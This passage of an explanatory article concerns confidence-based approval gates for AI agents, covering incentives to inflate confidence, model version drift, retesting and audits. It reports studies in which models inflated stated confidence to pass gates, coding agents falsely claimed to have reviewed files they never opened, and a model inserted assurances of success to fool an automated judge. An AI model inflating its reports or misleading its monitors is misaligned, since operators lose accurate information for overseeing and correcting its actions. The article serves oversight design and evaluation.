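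With no reward for passing the gate, choosing the best of 32 answers improved the Brier score by 50% compared with taking a single answer. When passing counted four times as much as accuracy, the score was 41% worse than with no such reward. Reports also bunched just above the 0.7 threshold. On tasks where the model's success rate was below 0.7, 66% of the selected reports were between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. All five hypothesis tests gave the same results with two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, though there was weaker evidence that inflation of reported confidence rises steadily with the weight given to passing.

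The reports predictably shifted toward the confidence level needed to pass the gate, since the software selected the ones that passed. The experiment shows that the ordinary variation among a model's answers includes enough inflated reports for selection to have this effect. It doesn't show how far training would shift a large agent's reports.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models how they would benefit from reporting high confidence. Six agents competed for two places in a web-search task. When selection brought a benefit, the agents raised their confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 96% of those eligible crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 52% still crossed, as one would expect if the score penalizes small lies near a cutoff only slightly.

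Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, gave a model its true chance of success on each task and let it signal high or low confidence to a simulated user. The model earned a fee whenever the user handed over the task, whether or not it succeeded, though failures could damage its reputation. It signaled high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. Poor self-knowledge can't explain the 56% figure, because the model had been given the odds.

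In a second experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering math questions correctly. Without the fee, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. The fee widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 points to 19. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, the share that were right fell from 87% to 74%. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers also fell by half.

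An operator can use recorded outcomes to correct the extra overconfidence, but not the loss of discrimination. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the reports in their first experiment would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the model inflated its reports could recover only 29% of that loss.

### The cost of inflating a word or a number

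The same model can be used to compare reporting confidence as a word with reporting it as a number, although Lovén and colleagues don't do so. The table below shows how much an agent's expected Brier score worsens when it inflates its report just enough to pass. The figures are a new calculation, not experimental results, and assume a threshold of 0.85 and an operator who scores "medium" as 0.75 and "high" as 0.95.

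| True probability of success | Number raised to 0.85 | "Medium" changed to "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| 0.849 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |

At 0.80, for example, the penalty is (0.75 − 0.80)² = 0.0025 for the honest word and (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 for the inflated word, so inflating the word adds 0.02. If d is the distance to the threshold, inflating the number adds a penalty of d² and inflating the word adds 0.4d. Inflating the word therefore adds a larger penalty than inflating the number whenever d is below 0.4.

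If approval is worth 0.01 to the agent, it gains by inflating a number when its true probability is at least 0.75, but gains by inflating a word only when that probability is at least 0.825. Asking for a word therefore prevents some misreports. Just below the threshold, however, the penalty for inflating is close to zero in both formats, so an agent at 0.849 will inflate either kind of report for almost any reward.

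The advantage also depends on the values the operator assigns to the words. The shop might score "high" (98–100%) and "medium" (90–98%) at their midpoints, 0.99 and 0.94. A refund with a 97% chance of success is closer to 0.99, so the agent would get a better score on average by calling it "high", even with no reward for passing the gate. To make 98% the dividing line, the two values must be equally far from it, such as 0.97 and 0.99. Calling a "medium" refund "high" then adds only 0.04d to the agent's expected penalty, where d is the gap between 0.98 and the true probability. If the true probability is between 90% and 94%, that is less than the agent would add by reporting 98% as a number.

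### The economic case for coarse reports

Economists have a different argument for coarse reports, which applies when nobody checks the reports against outcomes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender and a receiver who makes the decision and wants a somewhat different result from the sender. They proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

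Suppose an operator gives an agent a share of a computing budget equal to its estimated chance of success, and the agent always wants 0.1 more than its actual chance. Assume every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An exact number isn't credible because the agent would gain by adding 0.1, but "low" and "high" can be credible if the cutoff between them is 0.3. The operator then gives 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high", the midpoints of the two intervals. An agent with a chance of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both shares, so agents below the cutoff prefer "low" and agents above it prefer "high". If the agent wants only 0.05 more, three words can be credible, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47.

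This is a poor model of a strict gate, although it seems to support using low, medium and high. The top level in the example runs from 0.47 to 1, while the shop needs one that starts at 0.98. The agent also doesn't want the largest possible budget. An agent that always wants approval, and faces no penalty for a false report, will use whichever word gets approval, so no choice of words makes its report credible.

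The larger difference is that an operator can compare an agent's reports with outcomes and penalize false ones. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik treats talk that carries no penalty for lying and evidence that nobody can fake as two extremes, with many cases between them. A scored confidence report is one of these. If the penalty outweighs the gain from lying, exact numbers can be credible too.

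Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, explain why organizations that certify quality often publish "pass" instead of "73 out of 100". A seller who would score 73 may not want the public to know it, but will apply for a certificate that better sellers also hold. The public can learn more from coarse grades because more sellers apply, and sometimes pass-fail grading is the most informative. The argument assumes that sellers choose whether to apply and that the certifier measures their quality. With an AI agent, the operator can require a confidence report for every action, and the agent grades its own work. Coarse grades might help if the agent could bypass the confidence check, but then the operator should block the bypass.

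### Inflation without deception

Training can also raise confidence when there is no gate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes a Qwen model whose developers rewarded only correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that such a reward doesn't penalize guessing. It proposes adding a Brier score and proves that the best policy under the combined reward is both accurate and calibrated. This proof doesn't contradict Lovén and colleagues, because it assumes that the reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If the developer also rewarded the model for passing a gate, the model would again have an incentive to inflate its confidence.

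An agent is deliberately deceptive only if it estimates one probability and reports a higher one to get approval. Lovén and colleagues say that their model describes what training rewards, and that a real agent needn't know p or choose to misstate it. Kumaran found that after a model had answered, its internal activity indicated whether it would later withhold the answer, largely independently of whether the answer was right. If stated confidence partly reflects this readiness to commit to an answer, training an agent to finish tasks could raise its stated confidence without any intention to mislead.

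Arghal and colleagues' first experiment comes closer to deception, since the model was given the true odds. When it expected one of the two signals to pay more, it chose that signal 95% of the time. But the researchers had built the fee into the experiment, so the result shows how a model responds to such an incentive, not that deployed agents pursue one on their own.

Inflated confidence in a refund decision costs the shop the same whether it comes from training or from the agent's strategy, but the remedy may differ. If training has added three points to every report, the shop can subtract them. An agent that inflates its reports strategically could respond to a higher threshold by reporting a higher number.

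There is strong evidence that deployed agents overstate what they have done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real conversations with developers. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions and found that problems between agents and users became less frequent overall, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them.

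Current leading models overstate what they have done even without pressure to lie. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In just over half of those incomplete runs, the agent finished by claiming it had reviewed everything, and in more than a quarter it didn't mention the unopened files.

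These studies examine agents' claims about finished work, not their stated probability that a proposed action will succeed, and they don't compare the same agent with and without a gate. They make it more plausible that gates lead agents to inflate their confidence, but there is still no direct evidence that this has happened in deployed agents.

### Taking approval out of the reward

The most direct remedy is to make the training reward independent of the gate's decision. The shop's developer could give the agent the same credit for a correct refund whether or not a person reviewed it first. The reviewer's verdict shows whether a held refund was correct, so the agent loses no reward by honestly reporting 97%.

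An agent can still gain indirectly from avoiding review. If reviews are slow and the agent has a deadline, waiting for one refund to be reviewed leaves less time for the next. Users may also give better ratings to an agent that interrupts them less, and the developer may train on those ratings. The operator should therefore check everything that affects the reward, not just the part that mentions the gate.

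If agents still benefit from being selected, the developer can try to cancel that benefit. Zhou and colleagues did this, then scored a random sample of reports, including some from agents that weren't selected. The agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With a Brier score alone, 75% crossed the cutoff by misreporting, compared with 2% when the benefit was also canceled. Also charging agents for displacing better candidates reduced this to 1%. But the method needs an accurate estimate of the benefit. In simulations where the estimate was wrong by 5%, the method led to the right selection only about 15% of the time, or 47% with the extra charge.

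Lovén and colleagues also propose that the operator commit in advance to which tasks the agent may do alone, and have a competent person or stronger model do the rest. For the shop, that could mean sending every supplier payout to a person whatever confidence the agent reports, so the agent would gain nothing by inflating its confidence on payouts. For tasks that still depend on reported confidence, however, Lovén and colleagues assume that something enforces honest reports, but don't explain how to enforce them.

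### Separating the assessor from the actor

The other remedy is to have a second AI model report the confidence, with a reward that depends only on accuracy. In Lovén and colleagues' analysis, this assessor has no incentive to inflate its report, because it gains nothing when the action runs. The result requires the assessor's estimate of the true probability to be as accurate as the actor's.

Small errors in an assessor's estimates can let through actions that should be reviewed, while barely changing its average score. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. They add only 0.0001 to the assessor's Brier score, but a refund with a 97% chance of success would pass the 98% threshold about 16% of the time. Developers should therefore test an assessor on actions near the threshold as well as checking its average score.

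A second model may also share the first one's overconfidence. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate agent running on the same model judged the work and was still badly overconfident. Using a separate agent removes the reward for inflating confidence but doesn't correct errors that both agents learned in training.

An actor whose reward still depends on approval can learn to persuade the assessor instead of inflating its own report. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output. Its scores from an automated judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. The assessor should therefore work mainly from records that the actor can't write, such as the order history and the payment service's replies.

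Yang and colleagues' detector shows that checking against records can work. It compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the log of what the agent did, looking for the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found. It scored 93% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it had access to the log but was given only a general request to find unfaithful claims. Predicting whether a refund will hold up for 30 days is harder, because the log can't yet contain the answer.

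The operator can also bring the incentive back when choosing an assessor. If a shop tries several assessors and keeps the one that sends the fewest refunds to review, it is selecting for high confidence, much as the software did in the 540 configurations. The shop should instead compare assessors on the total cost of errors and reviews.

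## Retesting the gate when the model changes

A confidence gate can stop working after a model update even if nobody changes the gate's code and the new version is as accurate as the old one. Suppose the shop's refund agent applies the definitions correctly, calling routine refunds "high", unusual ones "medium" and disputed ones "low". A new version then proposes the same refunds, with the same success rates, but calls the unusual ones "high". The gate now lets 8,000 refunds a month run instead of 5,000, so the unsupervised share rises from 50% to 80% and the shop loses an extra $6,000 a month. This is version drift, a change in what a confidence report means after someone replaces or updates the underlying model.

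The usual checks would miss this. Accuracy tests show no difference, and the success rate of refunds rated "high" falls from 99.5% to 98.6%, still above the shop's 98% threshold. The shop also has to wait 30 days for each outcome. It can measure the share of refunds rated "high" much sooner, without waiting for outcomes. At about 330 refunds a day, a true share of 50% varies by only two or three percentage points from day to day, so a jump to 80% would be obvious on the first evening.

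### Self-reported confidence in successive versions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of versions. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models also stated the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered physical puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could only guess, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

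| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |

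The Brier score improved at every step, but calibration didn't. From Opus 4.1 to 4.5, the Brier score fell while the ECE rose slightly, perhaps by chance. This can happen because the Brier score also rewards accuracy and discrimination. The next step, to Opus 4.6, matters more for a gate because the ECE halved, so the same stated confidence no longer meant the same thing. Accuracy barely changed, so an operator who compared only accuracy would have missed this.

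A newer model can also be much worse calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, the highest of all 15 models and well above both Gemini 2.5 models. It isn't a direct successor to either, because it belongs to a cheaper class, but operators do switch to cheaper models.

A gate that corrects for a model's errors in confidence can need retesting even when the new version is better. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 14 models in June 2026 and five new ones in July whether each of 198 portraits was real. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 6.8 percentage points below its accuracy of 87.1%. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average confidence 0.1 points above its accuracy of 92.8%. Average confidence therefore rose from about 80% to about 93%, so a gate with a cutoff of 90% would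 probably have let through many more of the new model's answers. An operator who kept adding seven points to correct for GPT-5.5's low confidence would have made Sol's too high.

The July models were better calibrated as a group. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 points, whereas the July models ranged from 5.7 points underconfident to 3.3 points overconfident. Three of the July models were also 8.5 to 12.4 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with 7.8 points for the best June model. The two groups include models from different companies, so this mostly doesn't compare successive versions of the same model.

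A new model can be better calibrated on average without its confidence reports being useful to a gate. In Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, so its calibration was almost perfect on average. But across all the matching tests, Sol's confidence had practically no correlation with whether it was right (−0.015), so a gate couldn't have used it to separate right answers from wrong ones. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how common this is.

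Operators can't easily look up such changes. The GPT-4 report included calibration curves, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no calibration measures in any of the later reports it surveyed. The survey covers major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and seven other developers, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. It doesn't cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5, whose reports may include such measures. Operators could spot large changes from a published curve, but calibration on exam questions wouldn't show the success rate of refunds that the agent rated "high" confidence.

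### Shifts in models that rate other work

Researchers have measured larger shifts in models that grade papers and essays. Grading someone else's work differs from rating confidence in one's own action, but in both cases the model puts its judgment on a scale and a fixed cutoff determines what happens.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, using the conference's four-point scale from clear rejection to clear acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% one of the two accepting scores, while Opus 5.5 gave 10%. On 60 papers, the share fell by 53 percentage points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison. When Guo reran the same versions on 24 papers, at most five switched between rejecting and accepting scores.

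The update changed the ranking of papers less than it changed the ratings. In a separate comparison of 57 papers, the two Opus versions also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. The shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points, but their percentile estimates correlated at 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, depending on the version, so the update also changed the ranking somewhat.

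Part of the problem was that the models hardly used the scale. The twenty models in the main sample gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so the scale had only two levels in practice. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave almost every paper a 2. On a small set of papers that the previous year's conference had already decided, their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.51. The percentiles they gave had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.72, so the models had some useful information that their ratings didn't show.

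Explaining the scale didn't make the versions score alike. Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30%. Opus 4.6 gave 92% of the papers one of those scores, and Opus 5.5 gave 12%. Two versions may also apply the shop's written definition of "high" differently.

Another of Guo's experiments matters to a shop that uses a separate model to assess its agent. Guo removed the scores from reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the remaining text. It gave accepting scores to more than a third of the Opus 4.6 reviews and to 1% of the Opus 5.5 reviews. The scorer was the same, so the difference came from the text. A shop that updates its agent but keeps its assessor therefore still has to retest the gate if the assessor reads anything the agent writes.

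Updates don't always make models stricter. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve models graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
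| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Two successive updates of Claude Sonnet moved its scores in opposite directions, and one of them lowered the scores by 133 points. The correlation with human scores hardly changed (0.51, 0.51 and 0.53 across the three versions), so someone who checked only the correlation would have missed the drop.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, distinguish three ways an update can change a model's scores, each with its own remedy. Their examples come from models that scored machine-learning research proposals.

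- The origin shifts when the new version scores everything higher or lower but keeps the order. Qwen 3.6 was mostly like this, scoring about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than Qwen 3.5. The remedy is to recalibrate.
- The order changes when items swap places. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores. The operator has to score everything again or keep the old version.
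- Resolution is lost when the new version stops telling items apart. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. The remedy is not to use it.

The Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Only its scores had stopped working, so someone reading its explanations in a log would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model could still distinguish good code from bad. A gate therefore needs to be tested with the prompt it will use and on the kind of action it will control.

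All three failures can happen to the shop's refund gate. The table shows an extreme case of each, with the agent's actual success rates unchanged.

| Change in the new version | Refunds it calls "high" | Unsupervised share | Success rate of "high" | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | routine | 50% | 99.5% | $25,000 |
| Shifted origin | routine and unusual | 80% | 98.6% | $31,000 |
| Changed order | a random half of all refunds | 50% | 94.9% | $71,500 |
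| Lost resolution | all | 100% | 94.9% | $103,000 |

The shop has to check the unsupervised share and also compare the success rate of "high" with the 98% threshold. The share stays at 50% despite the changed order, and the success rate comparison doesn't reveal the shifted origin.

If a new model's numeric confidence estimates all shift by the same amount, the shop can usually move its cutoff to match. If the model reports only low, medium or high, the same shift can put both routine and unusual refunds in "high", and no rule based on the levels can then separate them. The shop would have to change what it asks the model, perhaps by defining "high" as at least 99%, or use other information, such as the type of refund.

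If a new model version changes its confidence labels but still labels routine refunds differently from the others, the shop can fix the gate by changing which label passes. Suppose the new version is stricter and calls routine refunds "medium" and all the others "low". No refund passes a gate that requires "high", but the shop can let "medium" refunds run, which brings the share handled without review back to 50%.

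Recalibration can't restore a changed order in either format. It can only show how often each level or number now succeeds, which will usually lead the shop to review more refunds. It can't restore lost resolution either, but another format may still work, as the GPT models' percentiles did when their ratings failed. That is a good reason to log a number beside the word even if the gate doesn't use it.

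Recalibration also leaves many errors on individual items. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 human-graded essays removed the false 133-point decline almost exactly, on average. But after the same correction, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper models, still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600, down from 57%. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.4 and its replacement, GPT-5.5, put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff, and that recalibration reduced this to 19%.

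### Whether words are more stable than numbers

Three levels absorb small changes between model versions, which is one argument for using them, but a numeric cutoff absorbs the same changes if the levels are just ranges of the number. Suppose an update raises all of the refund agent's estimates by half a percentage point, from 99.5% to 100% for routine refunds and from 97% to 97.5% for unusual ones. The words stay the same, and so do the decisions of a numeric gate with a cutoff of 98%, so the change does no harm in either case. Both gates depend on the same boundary at 98%, so they fail in the same updates.

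If the next update adds another half point, all 3,000 unusual refunds cross the cutoff, whether the agent gives its confidence in words or numbers. With numbers to one decimal place, the shop could have seen after the first update that these refunds were halfway to the cutoff. With words, the share of "high" would have stayed at 50% and then jumped to 80%. Real estimates vary within each group, so the jump would be less sudden, but the shop would still get an earlier warning from the numbers.

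Numeric confidence scores can also jump when the model changes, because models tend to report a few values repeatedly. GPT-5.2, for example, often reports 95. If its successor often reported 90 instead, a gate with a cutoff of 95 would hold many more actions for review.

Guo found that numeric scales drift along with verbal ones. When Guo asked only for a percentile and a probability of acceptance, the median percentile was 65 for Opus 4.6 and 41 for Opus 5.5, so a fixed cutoff would have failed there too. But the numbers were easier to correct. When each version selected the top 30% by its own percentiles, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using the original ratings, which was no better than chance.

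This repair made the versions consistent but didn't clearly improve their agreement with human reviewers. It would also be dangerous in a gate. If the shop always let the agent issue the half of its refunds it was most confident about without review, a less reliable agent would still act on the same share and fail more often. The shop needs to hold the success rate constant and let that share change.

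No published study seems to have compared how a model's low, medium or high confidence ratings and its numeric confidence scores change after the same update. The closest evidence is the ratings of papers, which give no reason to expect that the three levels will need less retesting than numeric scores.

### The retest

The shop should test a new version before it issues any refunds without review:

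1. Pin the current version, which means specifying an exact release rather than a name that always points to the latest one. Record the prompt, any examples in it, the settings and the software that calls the model.
2. Keep a fixed set of past requests, with the agent's proposals and their outcomes.
3. Run the old and new versions side by side on the same set, and run the old one twice to measure its normal variation.
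4. Compare the share of actions at each confidence level and the success rate within each level.
5. Have a person review every action that the new version proposes until it passes.

A change to the prompt calls for a retest just as a new model does, so pinning the model's name isn't enough. When Guo replaced a coding tool's standing instructions with one line, Opus 4.6's accept share fell from 82% to 57%, while none of Opus 5.5's ratings changed. Kim and colleagues gave models different sets of labeled example portraits and found that about a quarter of their answers changed at least once in six runs, although some of that was ordinary variation.

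**What to put in the set.** A random sample of the shop's refunds would be half routine, so the shop should add more of the unusual ones, which are closest to the threshold. It should also keep the outcomes private, because a model may remember the answers to a public test. When shown only the titles of 60 papers that a conference had already accepted or rejected, Opus 5.5 recognized 28.

The test set has to cover both the new version's confidence ratings and its proposals. Asking the new version how confident it is in stored proposals shows whether it rates them differently from the old one. But it will also propose different refunds, and the outcome of an old proposal doesn't show whether a new one would succeed, so the new version also has to work through the original requests. The shop already knows what most of those customers were owed, so software can check most of the new proposals.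 A coding agent would need a test environment to run its changes in.

A new version that is better overall can still fail on cases that the old one handled, so checking average accuracy isn't enough. In Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), the old versions of small open models solved between 121 and 296 problems on one programming benchmark, depending on the model. The new versions failed on 17 to 40 of these. If the shop's new agent reports "high" confidence on such a case, it will act on its error without review.

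Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these failures. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler math, while comparing the two versions' token probabilities helped more often on harder math and code. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but this is so far only a proof of concept, and the operator has to keep both versions running.

Suppose the set has 200 routine, 200 unusual and 100 disputed refunds, and the old version labels them all correctly. The table gives invented results for the new version on the same stored proposals.

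| Old report | New: "high" | New: "medium" | New: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" (200 routine) | 196 | 4 | 0 |
| "Medium" (200 unusual) | 150 | 48 | 2 |
| "Low" (100 disputed) | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Unusual refunds make up a larger share of the set than of real refunds, so the shop has to weight each row by its share of real refunds to calculate how many the agent would handle without review. That share would rise from 50% to 0.5 × 98% + 0.3 × 75% + 0.2 × 0% = 71.5%.

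The new version gave 160 refunds a higher confidence rating than the old version did and only 6 a lower one, so its ratings have shifted upward overall. If it had lowered about as many ratings as it raised, and changed many more than the old version did between its own two runs, the order in which it ranks the refunds would have changed. If it had given nearly all the refunds the same rating, its ratings would distinguish between them less well than before.

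The new version may be right to move a refund into "high". About 6 of the 200 unusual refunds should be failures. If all 6 are among the 50 that the new version kept out of "high", it has probably learned to recognize them, because this would happen by luck only about once in 5,000 times. If 4 or 5 are among the 150 that moved up, it is doing no better than picking at random, and the gate has become worse.

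Zhang and Yang propose a similar test with about 200 model calls on 48 items. Under one of its rules, a model fails if it gives more than half the items the same score. That would be wrong for most gates, since an agent with mostly routine work should report "high" most of the time. The shop should instead compare how often the old and new versions report each level. Zhang and Yang's rule for detecting a changed ranking is easier to adopt. The ranking counts as changed if the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself across two runs.

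A small test set can underestimate a change. In the comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the 48 items showed 12.5% disagreement at the cutoff, compared with 33% in the larger pool. In Sunkavalli's audit, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change required about 100 essays. Confirming that refunds rated "high" still succeed at least 98% of the time takes many more cases than detecting a shift in the proportions of low, medium and high ratings.

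**When to change the question.** A prompt that suited the old version may not suit the new one. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge the quality of texts and state their confidence in each judgment. A prompt that warned them about overconfidence and asked them to argue both sides before answering generally improved their calibration. Newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept their accuracy with this prompt, while older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, became less accurate. If the shop tries several prompts on the new version, it should use half of the set to choose one and the other half to test it.

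While the old version of the model is still available, the shop can keep running it behind its existing gate and have the new version report on the same requests without acting. If the old version is gone, a person has to review every refund. That costs the shop $15,000 a month more than a working gate, but the reviewers' verdicts provide the data for the retest.

To pass, the new version has to meet the threshold for each type of action that will run at a given level, but it doesn't have to reproduce the old shares. If the new agent succeeds on 99% of unusual refunds instead of 97%, those refunds should run without review, and keeping the old gate would waste $2 on each.

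### Hosted models that change without notice

An operator who runs an open model can keep the same copy indefinitely. The provider of a hosted model can change the model or the software that runs it, and pinning a release only partly protects against this. Sunkavalli notes that several model names on the platform used for the essay audit could point to different versions over time. Zhang and Yang warn that a dated release of a hosted model doesn't guarantee frozen weights.

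To catch changes during the audit, Sunkavalli had every model grade the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end. In one round, Claude Sonnet 4 graded none of them because its provider had classified it as a legacy model and blocked access. Any failed request would have revealed the block. Sunkavalli repeated the essays mainly to detect a change that is harder to notice, in which a model keeps answering but grades differently.

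Ordinary variation makes that case hard to recognize. Kim and colleagues sent identical prompts to four hosted models 15 days apart, using the setting that makes answers most repeatable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers, Qwen3-VL 2.0%, GPT-5.5 9.1% and GPT-5.4 11.6%. The test couldn't separate random variation from changes by the providers. The shop therefore needs to record how much its own agent's reports normally vary before it can tell that something has changed.

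A company could ask its refund agent about the same 50 stored refunds every day, most of them close to the threshold, and track the share of new refunds that the agent rates "high" confidence. If that share changes but the ratings of the stored refunds don't, the customers' requests have probably changed, perhaps because a sale has led to more disputes. If both change, the model has probably changed.

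Token probabilities can reveal smaller changes, and Guo cites research that uses them to detect silent updates. But providers can stop returning them. According to Hsiao, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, and Claude never has. An update could therefore leave a gate that relies on them without a signal, so the shop should also log the confidence the model states in words.

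A gate should close when one of these checks raises an alarm and stay closed until the model passes the retest. Many services return a model identifier with each response, which the gate can compare with the pinned version before allowing any action.

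## Auditing categorical and numeric reports

An audit reviews actions the gate has already handled, while a retest determines whether a new version of the agent may act. The audit checks whether actions at each confidence level succeeded as often as promised, whether the gate followed its rule, and whether the agent inflated its reports. Whether the agent reports confidence in words or numbers matters little for the second check but a lot for the other two.

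### Checking the gate against its rule

Software can check whether the gate followed its rule for every action in the log, without knowing any outcomes. It uses the recorded report, the type of action and the rule in force that day to work out what the gate should have done, then compares that with what the gate did. If the rule required review for refunds rated "medium", one that ran without review is a violation even if the refund was correct.

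The log has to include the rule exactly as the software applied it. If a model often reports exactly 95, an auditor who checks its actions against "above 95" when the software used "at least 95" could find thousands of violations that never happened. The log also has to show what the software did when a report was missing or garbled.

This check misses two kinds of error. An action that bypassed the gate has no entry to replay, so the shop should also compare the log with the payment service's list of refunds. The code itself may also contain a bad rule, so somebody has to compare it with the written policy. The early Codex code, for example, could approve actions rated "high" risk, and a replay would have shown no error.

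### One success rate per level

The main argument for auditing categorical reports is that each level stands for a single claim. If "high" means a success rate of at least 98%, the auditor counts the successes among the "high" actions and tests one proportion. The table shows how many actions the auditor needs to support a given success rate with 95% confidence.

| Success rate to support | Actions needed with no failures | Actions needed with one failure |
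|---|---|---|
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each figure in the middle column is the number of successes in a row that would be too many to plausibly attribute to luck. If the true success rate were 98%, the probability of 149 successes in a row would be 0.98^149, or just under 5%.

These are the smallest samples that can pass, and a good agent will often fail the test with so few cases. Routine refunds succeed 99.5% of the time, but a sample of 149 has a 53% chance of including at least one failure. A test of 313 refunds that allows up to two failures is equally strict, and routine refunds pass it about 79% of the time.

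An audit needs far more outcomes when a level's success rate is close to its threshold. The shop's wide "high" category, which mixed routine and unusual refunds, succeeded 98.56% of the time. The shop would need about 3,500 outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing that this rate is above 98%, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a category at exactly 98%. It would collect them in about two weeks, but an agent that takes 20 actions a day would need six months.

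"Medium" covers 90% to 98%, so a "medium" report can be too low as well as too high. If "medium" refunds turn out to succeed 99% of the time, the agent is underconfident and the shop is paying for reviews it doesn't need.

### What binning can and can't verify

Almost every value of a continuous score, such as a token probability with many decimal places, occurs only once, even in a large dataset. An auditor can't tell from one refund reported at 98.3417% how often refunds with that score succeed. The auditor therefore has to group neighboring scores into bins, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

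Suppose a bin covers scores from 98% to 100%. Half of its refunds have a score of 98.5% and succeed 99.5% of the time, and the other half have a score of 99.5% and succeed 98.5% of the time. The average score and the average success rate are both 99%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated, even though every score is off by one percentage point and the refunds with higher scores succeed less often.

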